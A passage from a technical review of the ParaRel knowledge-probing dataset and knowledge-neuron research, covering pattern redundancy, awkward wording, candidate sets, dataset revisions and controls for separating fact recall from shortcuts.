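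n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, which is only an illustration, four patterns are worth 2.1 independent ones and 20 are worth 3.0. Redundancy therefore makes large relations less informative than their counts suggest, but it also narrows the gap between large and small ones. The swings in the two tables above are upper estimates of what happens in ParaRel.

Near-copies can also bias a score. A relation might have ten patterns, eight of which are variants of one sentence and always produce the same answer, while the other two each produce an answer that no other pattern gives. The eight variants form 28 of the 45 pairs, so Consistency is 62%. With only one of the variants, the relation would have three patterns and a Consistency of 0%. A neuron that responds to the variants' shared phrase would also survive the refining step, since it passes for 80% of the prompts.

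Nearly identical patterns are still useful for testing whether a model's answers are stable. For locating where a model recalls facts, it would be fairer to group similar patterns and count each group once.

### Which patterns and objects are awkward

For ParaRel*, their revision of the dataset, Hagström and colleagues flagged 21 patterns in six relations as unidiomatic:

| Relation | Flagged patterns | Example or problem |
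|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 2 | Claude Arrieu is native to Paris |
| Place of death | 4 | Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh |
| Country of citizenship | 1 | [X] is France citizen |
| Occupation | 5 | "[X] works as [Y]" lacks "a" or "an" |
| Named after | 5 | [X] was named in [Y]'s honor |
| Capital of | 4 | [Y]'s capital is [X] |

The flags are a rough guide. Hagström and colleagues explain the last nine only with the word "apostrophe", but "Italy's capital is Rome" is ordinary English. Those nine patterns may cause trouble instead because the object comes before other words. "[X] expired at [Y]" has no flag, although it is at least as odd as "died at".

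Studies of left-to-right models have to drop 10 of the 21 flagged patterns anyway, because those patterns don't end with the object. The other 11 concern place of birth, place of death and occupation.

In three relations, the object can make the sentence awkward. ParaRel takes its objects from a database, where they appear without articles and usually in the singular. This leads to sentences such as "Solar Mass is named after Sun". For field of work, the flagged objects include "bird" and "astronomer", so a model has to complete "specializes in" with a word that doesn't fit. The third relation is "part of", with objects such as "car" and "skeleton".

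### How much awkward wording lowers consistency

Hagström and colleagues compared pairs of patterns in the six relations by whether neither, one or both patterns had a flag. The last column of the table is a correction, explained below.

| Model | Neither awkward | One awkward | Both awkward, as published | Both awkward, probable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
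| BERT-large | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Atlas-base | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Atlas-large | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

The published figures for pairs of two awkward patterns must contain an error, which casts doubt on the apparent finding that each awkward pattern makes results worse. Their standard deviation across the six relations is about 0.7, but six numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.55. A likely cause is the citizenship relation, which has only one flagged pattern and therefore no such pair. The published averages and spreads fit a calculation that used −1 as a placeholder for the missing value. Without it, the average over the other five relations is 0.58 for BERT-large and 0.67 for LLaMA 65B.

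This correction is an inference from the arithmetic. If it is right, the least consistent pairs are those that combine a natural pattern with an awkward one. Two awkward patterns agree more often, perhaps because they tend to be awkward in the same way. For example, all five flagged patterns for "named after" share a phrase, and all four for place of death use "at". An awkward pattern may therefore shift a model towards a different answer, which the model then repeats under similar patterns.

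The gap between natural and mixed pairs, 24 points for BERT-large and 15 for LLaMA 65B, doesn't depend on the faulty column. These averages are imprecise because they cover only six relations. For BERT-large, the standard deviation across relations is 0.21 for natural pairs and 0.26 for mixed ones. The two groups also contain different patterns, which may differ in more than grammar.

Even if the gap is entirely due to awkwardness, it explains only a small part of the overall inconsistency. If removing the flagged patterns raised all six relations from the level of mixed pairs to that of natural pairs, BERT-large's average over the 30 relations in ParaRel* would rise by 0.24 × 6/30, or about five points, from 0.60 to 0.65. LLaMA 65B would gain about three points, and both models would still often give inconsistent answers to patterns written in good English.

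Consistency is also lower on facts with awkward objects. BERT-large scores 0.45 on facts with a flagged object and 0.59 on the others in the same three relations. The gap is wider for the larger model, LLaMA 65B, which scores 0.43 and 0.68. One possible reason is that a better model assigns relatively more probability to fluent text. After "named after", it may give "the" a high probability, and among the permitted answers a person's name fits better than a bare "Sun". But the two groups contain different facts, and those with flagged objects may be harder for reasons unrelated to grammar.

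### The same problem in languages with more grammar

A cleaner test is to correct the grammar of a sentence while keeping the fact the same. Semenov and Sennrich (2025) did this in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* for MLAMA, a version of LAMA in 53 languages. MLAMA's creators translated the patterns and the names separately, which leads to the same kinds of grammatical error as in mParaRel.

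Semenov and Sennrich filled the English patterns with names first and then had Google Translate translate the whole sentences. For four Slavic languages, they also asked GPT-4o-mini to translate the sentences using the names from Wikidata. LLaMA-2-7B then had to rank the correct object above up to 50 others of the same type:

| Language | Filled-in patterns | Google Translate | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
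| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% | 54.5% |
| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% | 61.5% |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% | 49.2% |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% |

Better sentences raised scores in three of the four languages, and Google's translations also raised them in five non-Slavic languages. Grammar probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since a new translation can also replace a badly chosen word. GPT-4o-mini's sentences should be fluent too, but they raised scores by less and lowered them in Croatian.

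The form of the answer also mattered. In the Slavic languages, the model ranked the object with the correct ending well above its dictionary form, the only form MLAMA accepts. ParaRel has a mild version of this problem in English, where it uses "Sun" without "the". English has few such endings, so the effect on ParaRel's accuracy is probably smaller than in Czech or Russian.

### Should awkward items stay in the test?

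Hagström and colleagues suggest that researchers could either filter out the awkward items, so that the test measures factual knowledge under correct language use, or keep them and expect a good model to be robust to them. Hagström and colleagues favour robustness when the faults are this mild, because a person easily understands "died at Edinburgh".

Whether to keep or filter out ungrammatical sentences depends on the purpose of the test. A test of reliability should include them, preferably with a separate score, because many people write imperfect English and a model is unreliable for them if a wrong preposition changes its answer about where someone died. Filtering is better for localisation, because prompts that also make the model deal with a grammatical error are of little use for finding where it recalls a fact.

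### What awkward prompts could do to localisation

An awkward prompt can lower the probability of the correct answer, which limits the attribution scores. A neuron's exact score is how much the answer's probability falls without that neuron, so it can't be higher than the probability itself. Suppose the correct city has a probability of 40% after "died in" and 0.4% after "succumbed at", and the highest-scoring neurons reach 0.10 and 0.001. Because the threshold is a fifth of the highest score, a neuron needs 0.02 to pass for the first prompt but only 0.0002 for the second. Both passes count equally in the refining step, although a neuron that barely passes for the second prompt changes the probability by only 0.02 percentage points.

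Awkward prompts may also select neurons that handle grammar. The blank in "is ___ citizen" needs an adjective such as "French", but ParaRel's answer is "France". A neuron that raises the probability of nouns relative to adjectives would make "France" more likely and so get a high score, even if it had no connection to the person. The refining step should remove this neuron if only one pattern has the fault, but it may not if several patterns have similar faults. In a relation with seven patterns, five that lack the same article would be enough for a neuron to be kept.

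The opposite error is also possible. Of the eight place-of-death patterns that start with the subject and end with the object, four are flagged. A neuron that carries the fact but matters only under the four natural patterns would pass for 50% of the prompts, so a refining step with a 70% threshold would discard it. Awkward prompts may also account for some of the low overlap that Chen and colleagues found between wordings.

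The size of these effects on knowledge neurons is still unknown, because Hagström and colleagues and Semenov and Sennrich measured answers, not neurons. A researcher could test this directly by searching for knowledge neurons in the six relations with and without the flagged patterns. The test would need a control that removes the same number of unflagged patterns, since having fewer patterns changes the outcome of the refining step by itself.

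### Are machine-written patterns more varied?

ParaTrex, the machine-written collection that *UniArk* introduced, reduces the imbalance. It has 26 to 47 patterns per relation, so its largest set is less than twice the size of its smallest, compared with ten times in ParaRel. GPT-3.5-turbo was instructed to write five patterns of at most seven words and five of more than 15 for each relation. People then removed patterns that were too ambiguous or too similar to earlier ones.

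Eleven people accepted 92% of a sample of ParaTrex's paraphrases and recognised about 97% of the false paraphrases, which came from other relations. ParaRel's acceptance rate was slightly higher, at 95.5%, but the two checks used different procedures.

ParaTrex is more varied than ParaRel, but by much less than its size suggests. *UniArk* counts 8.46 different choices of words per relation in ParaTrex and 5.73 in ParaRel. That is only 1.5 times as many, although ParaTrex has 4.6 times as many patterns per relation. Its patterns also overlap less with each other on average, as measured by BLEU, which scores the word sequences that two sentences share. Some of that difference may come from length alone, since a sentence of six words can't overlap much with one of 20.

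A model's answers are better evidence of how varied the patterns are. After *UniArk*'s training to reduce inconsistency, BERT-large gave the same answer to both patterns in 71.3% of ParaRel's pairs and 62.9% of ParaTrex's. Having more patterns doesn't by itself lower the expected agreement, so ParaTrex's wordings must differ in ways that affect the model's answers, though some of these differences may be errors.

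ParaTrex's 45 patterns for "capital of" include both useful variety and padding. All ten of ParaRel's patterns contain the word "capital", but 13 of ParaTrex's don't, such as "[X] is the primary political center of [Y]". Patterns like this can expose a neuron tied to a single word. But the other 32 patterns, 71% of the list, do contain "capital", so a neuron that responds to the word could still narrowly pass a 70% threshold. It would miss that threshold in a left-to-right model, because only 17 of the patterns start with the subject and end with the object, and 11 of those (65%) contain the word.

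Five of the patterns vary a single formula. One is "[X] holds the title of being [Y]'s capital", and others replace "title" with "status" or "position". Other patterns change the meaning. "The government of [Y] is headquartered in [X]" is wrong for the Netherlands, whose capital is Amsterdam but whose government is in The Hague. One long pattern reverses the roles and calls [X] the division "where the municipality of [Y] serves as the capital".

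*UniArk* acknowledges that ParaTrex reduces awkward grammar but doesn't eliminate it, and notes that models are more likely to answer correctly after "works as a/an" than after "works as". The list for "capital of" also repeats "[Y]'s capital city is [X]", which Hagström and colleagues had flagged. Machine-written patterns can also be unnatural in a new way. For example, "is none other than" is grammatical but unusual in a plain statement of fact.

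### The same number of patterns for every relation

*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) instead has the same number of patterns for every relation, originally three. The dataset comes in a standard version and a larger one with 40,916 facts. Kissling and colleagues (2026) used the standard version to study confidence, and used ChatGPT to raise the number of patterns per relation to five. They showed it the existing patterns for each relation and asked for two more that were similar in meaning, simple and free of superfluous elements.

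Using the same number of patterns for every relation removes the bias from comparisons between relations. With five patterns each, a model that succeeds independently with each pattern 90% of the time would have a Consistent-Acc of 59% on every relation. The patterns may still vary more for some relations than for others. The request for simple sentences probably helps to avoid the padding in ParaTrex, but it also limits how far the new patterns can differ from the old ones.

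Five patterns are also few for localisation. At a threshold of 70%, a neuron has to pass for four of the five prompts, and a neuron that passes each prompt half the time would do so in 19% of cases. Some patterns would be unusable for a left-to-right model. The instructions given to ChatGPT include "[Y] wrote [X]" as an example of a good addition. This pattern works in BEAR because the models score complete sentences, but a search for the neurons behind the author's name would have to drop it because the sentence begins with the answer.

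## What is lost by restricting the answers?

An object such as "Sun" is awkward partly because ParaRel accepts only the exact words on a list. Elazar and colleagues kept a fact only if its object was a single token in the vocabulary of every model they tested, which left 26,813 facts. They then limited each model's answers to the relation's candidate set.

ParaRel requires each object to be a single token in every model's vocabulary, so each answer takes only one prediction and all the models can be tested on the same questions. This excludes many names. "Buenos Aires" has two words and therefore takes at least two tokens in BERT, so ParaRel cannot include any fact with that object. One-word names can also be excluded, because tokenisers keep common strings whole and split rare ones, so the filter favours well-known objects.

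The candidate set excludes non-answers such as "tv", so a researcher can see which network the model ranks highest without first teaching it what kind of answer to give.

### Why the fact counts differ

Studies that use ParaRel report different numbers of facts:

| Facts | Relations | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| 26,813 | 38 | Object is one token in every model that Elazar and colleagues tested |
| 23,097 | 31 | The N-1 relations only |
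| 21,830 | 30 | ParaRel*, the 2023 revision |
| 27,738 | 34 | Relations with at least four patterns, used by Dai and colleagues |
| 27,610 | 36 | Used by Chen and colleagues |

The first three numbers are consistent. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 3,716 facts for the seven N-M relations, and ParaRel* is a reduced version of the N-1 relations.

The 27,738 facts that Dai and colleagues used can't be a subset of the 26,813, even though they cover four fewer relations. The most likely explanation is a looser token rule, since Dai and colleagues studied only BERT and didn't need to exclude names that RoBERTa or ALBERT would split.

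The figure of 27,610 is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues say they excluded two relations that had no paraphrases, but every relation in ParaRel has at least two patterns. Their table of examples also lists 39 relations, one more than ParaRel contains. Fakepedia started from 27,610 facts too, so both may have used the same copy of the data. The differences are small, but two studies that report a percentage of "ParaRel facts" may not be describing the same facts.

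### What the list of candidates hides

Suppose a model completes "Seinfeld originally aired on" with "television" at 30% probability, "NBC" at 2% and "ABC" at 1%. For "Seinfeld premiered on", it gives "Thursday" 25%, "NBC" 0.2% and "ABC" 0.1%. Because ParaRel restricts the answers, it records NBC both times and counts the model as correct and consistent. This result doesn't reflect that the model's top predictions were "television" and "Thursday", or that the probability of "NBC" fell to a tenth.

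Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the list makes the task easier, and argue that consistency would be lower without it. This is plausible but not certain. Without the list, a model that completed every prompt about *Seinfeld* with "television" would be perfectly consistent, but it might switch between NBC and ABC when restricted to the list.

Some of the difference in Consistency between relations may also come from the number of permitted answers. The relation that places something on a continent has five candidates: Africa, Americas, Antarctica, Asia and Europe. Two random guesses would agree 20% of the time with five candidates, but only 1% of the time with 100.

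Some objects are also much more common than others. The baseline that always gives a relation's most common object is 100% consistent and has an Accuracy of 23.1%, so on average that object is correct for almost a quarter of the facts. With 100 equally common objects, its Accuracy would be 1%. The standard deviation across relations is 21.0 percentage points, so some relations are much more skewed than the average.

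These two numbers also give a minimum for how often facts share an object. If the most common object accounts for a share p of a relation's facts, two randomly chosen facts both have it with a probability of p². Averaged over the relations, this is the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation:

0.231² + 0.210² ≈ 0.10

So at least one in ten pairs of facts from the same relation share a correct answer, even before counting pairs with a less common object in common.

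A model can score well on such data by repeating a few popular answers. Hagström and colleagues therefore propose a stricter measure, which counts a pair of patterns only if both answers are the same and correct. Among facts that BERT-large gets right with at least one pattern, its answers agree for 64% of pairs, but they are also correct for only 57%. For LLaMA 65B, the figures are 73% and 69%. Even on facts the models seem to know, they sometimes give the same wrong answer to both patterns.

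### How ParaRel* came about

Hagström and colleagues found that 647 of the 23,097 N-1 entries had a subject that occurred more than once in the same relation. Only 15 were exact repetitions of a fact. Of the 647 entries, 280 were in the official language relation, 74 in location and 64 in "part of". Eight relations had no repeated subjects.

When a subject appears more than once with different objects, no model can get every entry right. A model gives the same answer to the same prompt each time, so if the data list two official languages for a country, its answer will count as wrong for at least one of the two entries. Even a perfect model could get no more than about 84% of the official-language entries right.

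To make ParaRel*, Hagström and colleagues removed the official-language relation, which had 900 entries. From the other relations, they removed all 367 entries with repeated subjects instead of keeping one for each subject. This left 23,097 − 900 − 367 = 21,830 facts in 30 relations. The overall results barely changed. BERT-large's Consistency is 61.1% on the original data and 60% on ParaRel*.

Elazar and colleagues found two further problems, which they flagged without removing the facts. In 12 relations, the candidate set contains answers that overlap in meaning. The list for place of birth includes both Glasgow and Scotland, and the one for field of work has both biology and science. For religion, a model has to choose between "Christian" and "Christianity". They write that naming a city under one pattern and its country under another is not a contradiction, but Consistency compares only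 the words, so it counts these answers as contradictory.

In nine relations, the answer appears in the subject for more than a fifth of the facts. For example, Nokia produced the Nokia N9, so a model can complete that prompt by copying a word from the subject.

The table shows Consistency with and without each problem. The columns on visible answers compare facts within the same nine relations. The columns on overlapping answers compare the 12 affected relations with the other 18.

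| Model | Answer visible in subject | Answer not visible | Overlapping candidates | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| BERT-large | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Atlas-base | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Atlas-large | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The gap for visible answers is 29 points in BERT-base and still 10 points in LLaMA 65B. Copying is the obvious explanation, although models don't always copy, as BERT-large's wrong answers about Yahoo! Messenger showed. The facts may also differ in other ways. For example, products named after their makers may be better known.

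The evidence on overlapping answers is weaker because it compares different relations. Five of the 12 affected relations also have awkward patterns or objects, which could lower consistency even if no answers overlapped. A fairer test would count overlapping answers, such as Glasgow and Scotland, as the same and recalculate the score for the same facts.

### A neuron for the fact or for the answer?

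These restrictions can also mislead a search for knowledge neurons. If many facts have the same few answers, a neuron that merely promotes a common answer can be mistaken for a knowledge neuron for each fact with that answer.

A word's score comes from comparing the model's final vector with the word's own vector. Ignoring later layers, a neuron with activation a and value vector v changes the score of a word y by about

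a · (v · u_y)

where u_y is the vector for y. Suppose one neuron responds only to *Yes Minister* and another responds to many texts about British institutions. Both may have a value vector that points towards "BBC". On prompts about *Yes Minister*, both raise the probability of the correct answer and may get the same attribution score. They differ in when they become active, which prompts about a single fact can't reveal. Rewording doesn't help either, because the answer is BBC every time.

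*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* identifies a neuron in BERT that promotes plurals as a class, and BERT may have similar neurons for the answers to factual prompts. Facts from different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average, but most such facts also have different objects, so neurons for answer words could be common without raising this average much. If 1% of the pairs had the same object and shared all of their roughly four neurons, this would add only 0.04. An average for pairs that share an object would be more informative.

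Some high-scoring neurons may not promote the answer. Balogh found that, on average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a prompt in GPT-2 Small's last layer belonged to the same group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Setting a prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Balogh attributes this to these neurons pushing the model towards function words such as "the". The result covers one layer of a small left-to-right model, and Balogh leaves open whether it applies to BERT.

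The candidate set could help here. Attribution scores usually use the answer's probability among all words, but a researcher could use its share of the probability within the candidate set:

share of y = P(y) ÷ sum of P over all candidates

Suppose NBC has a probability of 4%, ABC has 1%, and there are no other candidates. If removing a neuron halves both, the neuron's ordinary score is 2 percentage points, the drop in NBC's probability. Its new score is zero, because NBC's share of the candidates' total probability stays at 80%. The new score would therefore filter out neurons that favour all TV networks equally or that shift probability between names and function words, but not a neuron that promotes only the word "NBC".

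### A control with shared answers

To detect such neurons, a researcher could compare facts that share an object but not a relation. ParaRel has suitable facts. *Yes Minister* was originally aired on the BBC, and the broadcaster Henry Swanzy worked for the BBC. After finding neurons for the fact about *Yes Minister*, the researcher would set them to zero and measure the probability of the correct answer to other prompts:

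| Test prompt | Correct answer | Shared with the original fact | What a large effect would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Yes Minister* premiered on ___ | BBC | The whole fact | The neurons work under another wording |
| Henry Swanzy works for ___ | BBC | The object | They promote the word "BBC" |
| *Seinfeld* originally aired on ___ | NBC | The relation | They serve the relation or TV networks in general |
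| The original language of *Yes Minister* is ___ | English | The subject | They carry information about the series |

Neurons specific to the fact should matter for the first prompt but have little effect on the others. The test would need many facts for each comparison, as well as wordings that were not used to select the neurons.

A failure would not show that the model lacks the fact. The model might combine one neuron for British television, another for broadcasters and a third for the word "BBC". Together they could produce the right answer even though none is specific to *Yes Minister*.

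The published work on knowledge neurons in ParaRel doesn't seem to include this control, but several studies have run parts of it. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for neurons tied to a relation rather than to a single fact. Its test prompts shared the relation, but no subjects or objects, with the prompts used to find the neurons, so an effect on them can't come from a neuron for one answer word. Deactivating more of a relation's neurons impaired more of its facts, though which facts were impaired varied. The paper also measured the effect on other relations. This comparison is needed because a neuron for cities would affect every relation whose answer is a city, such as place of birth and place of death.

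Fierro and colleagues also copied vectors between prompts in the same language that had different subjects and relations, such as "The capital of France is" and "The language spoken in Germany is". When they copied the last vector of the first prompt into the second at some middle layers, the model answered "Berlin", which means that the vector carried the relation "capital" but not yet the answer "Paris". At later layers, it answered "Paris". A vector that simply promoted "Paris" could not have produced "Berlin", so the experiment can show at which layers the answer word arrives. However, it tests whole vectors and doesn't identify individual neurons.

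### Separating recall from shortcuts

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* is the most thorough attempt to separate recall from other ways of getting an answer. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned the fact, or because the name looks Swedish. The researchers, who include the main creators of ParaRel*, built a dataset called PRISM that sorts such cases for GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. They used seven ParaRel relations with at least five usable patterns each.

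An answer counted as confident if it was among the model's top three under at least five patterns. To count as exact recall, it also had to be correct and pass three filters, which removed answers that overlapped with the subject, that the model could guess from a person's name, or that it favoured when given the pattern alone. The subject also had to be popular enough on Wikipedia that the model had probably learned the fact. For GPT-2 XL, 191 facts met these criteria.

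To collect examples of shortcuts, the researchers put invented names into the patterns. A model can't have memorised the birthplace of a person who doesn't exist, so a confident answer must come from something else, such as the form of the name. They then repeated the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues, and also measured how much the answer's probability fell when they blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the groups differed clearly:

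| Type of answer | Most important position in causal tracing | Largest fall after blocking attention to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Subject's last token, in middle feed-forward layers | About 80% |
| Shortcut | No single position | At most about 20% |
| Guess | End of the prompt, in late layers | About 40% |
| Ordinary text, not a fact | End of the prompt, in late layers | About 7% |

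When the researchers mixed recalled answers, shortcuts and guesses in roughly equal parts, the average again peaked at the subject's last token, though about two thirds of the examples came from groups without that peak. An average can therefore make it look as if a model retrieves facts in one place even if many of its answers are not recalled. This is a concern for earlier work, because of the 1,209 CounterFact examples that Meng and colleagues used for tracing, the researchers judged that 510 probably relied on shortcuts and 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised.

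PRISM supports the view that middle feed-forward layers matter for recall, since the peak is clearest where recall is most likely. But the shortcut examples have unfamiliar, invented subjects and the recalled facts have popular ones, so some of the contrast between the groups may reflect how familiar the names are. The filters also missed some cases. Because the experiments measured layers and positions, they can't show whether a particular neuron stores a fact or promotes its answer.

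An answer that appears in the prompt can distort the results of causal tracing in particular. Adding noise to the subject "Nokia N9" also corrupts "Nokia", the word the model could copy. Restoring a vector at that position may bring the word back, which would look like the recall of a fact about the phone.

### Longer answers and newer tokenisers

Later studies have found ways to accept longer answers. To test LLaMA, Hagström and colleagues calculated the probability of each complete candidate and chose the most probable one. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step. Extra tokens can only lower this product, but the drop is small if the rest of a name is nearly certain after its first part. This method still needs a set of candidates.

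Fierro and colleagues let the models write freely and looked for an exact match with the object or one of its aliases. A model that writes "tv" rightly fails this test. If a model wrote an article or another filler word first, they added it to the prompt, so that the next token was the start of the object. But when only the first token is traced, a component that promotes "New" would seem important for both "New York" and "New Zealand".

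*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) extends the attribution score to answers of several tokens by following the model's most probable token at each step. Like Dai and colleagues, it then keeps the neurons shared by enough differently worded questions. This covers more names, but it may also include neurons that only complete a word the model has already begun.

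New tokenisers make the original rule hard to maintain. A fact stays in the shared set only if its object is one token in every model's vocabulary, so adding a model can only shrink the set. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and Llama 3's has about 128,000, so Llama 3 can represent more names as single tokens. If researchers reuse ParaRel's original facts without checking them, they may score a whole name in one model and only its first piece in another. Some of the difference in the neurons they find could then come from the tokenisers.
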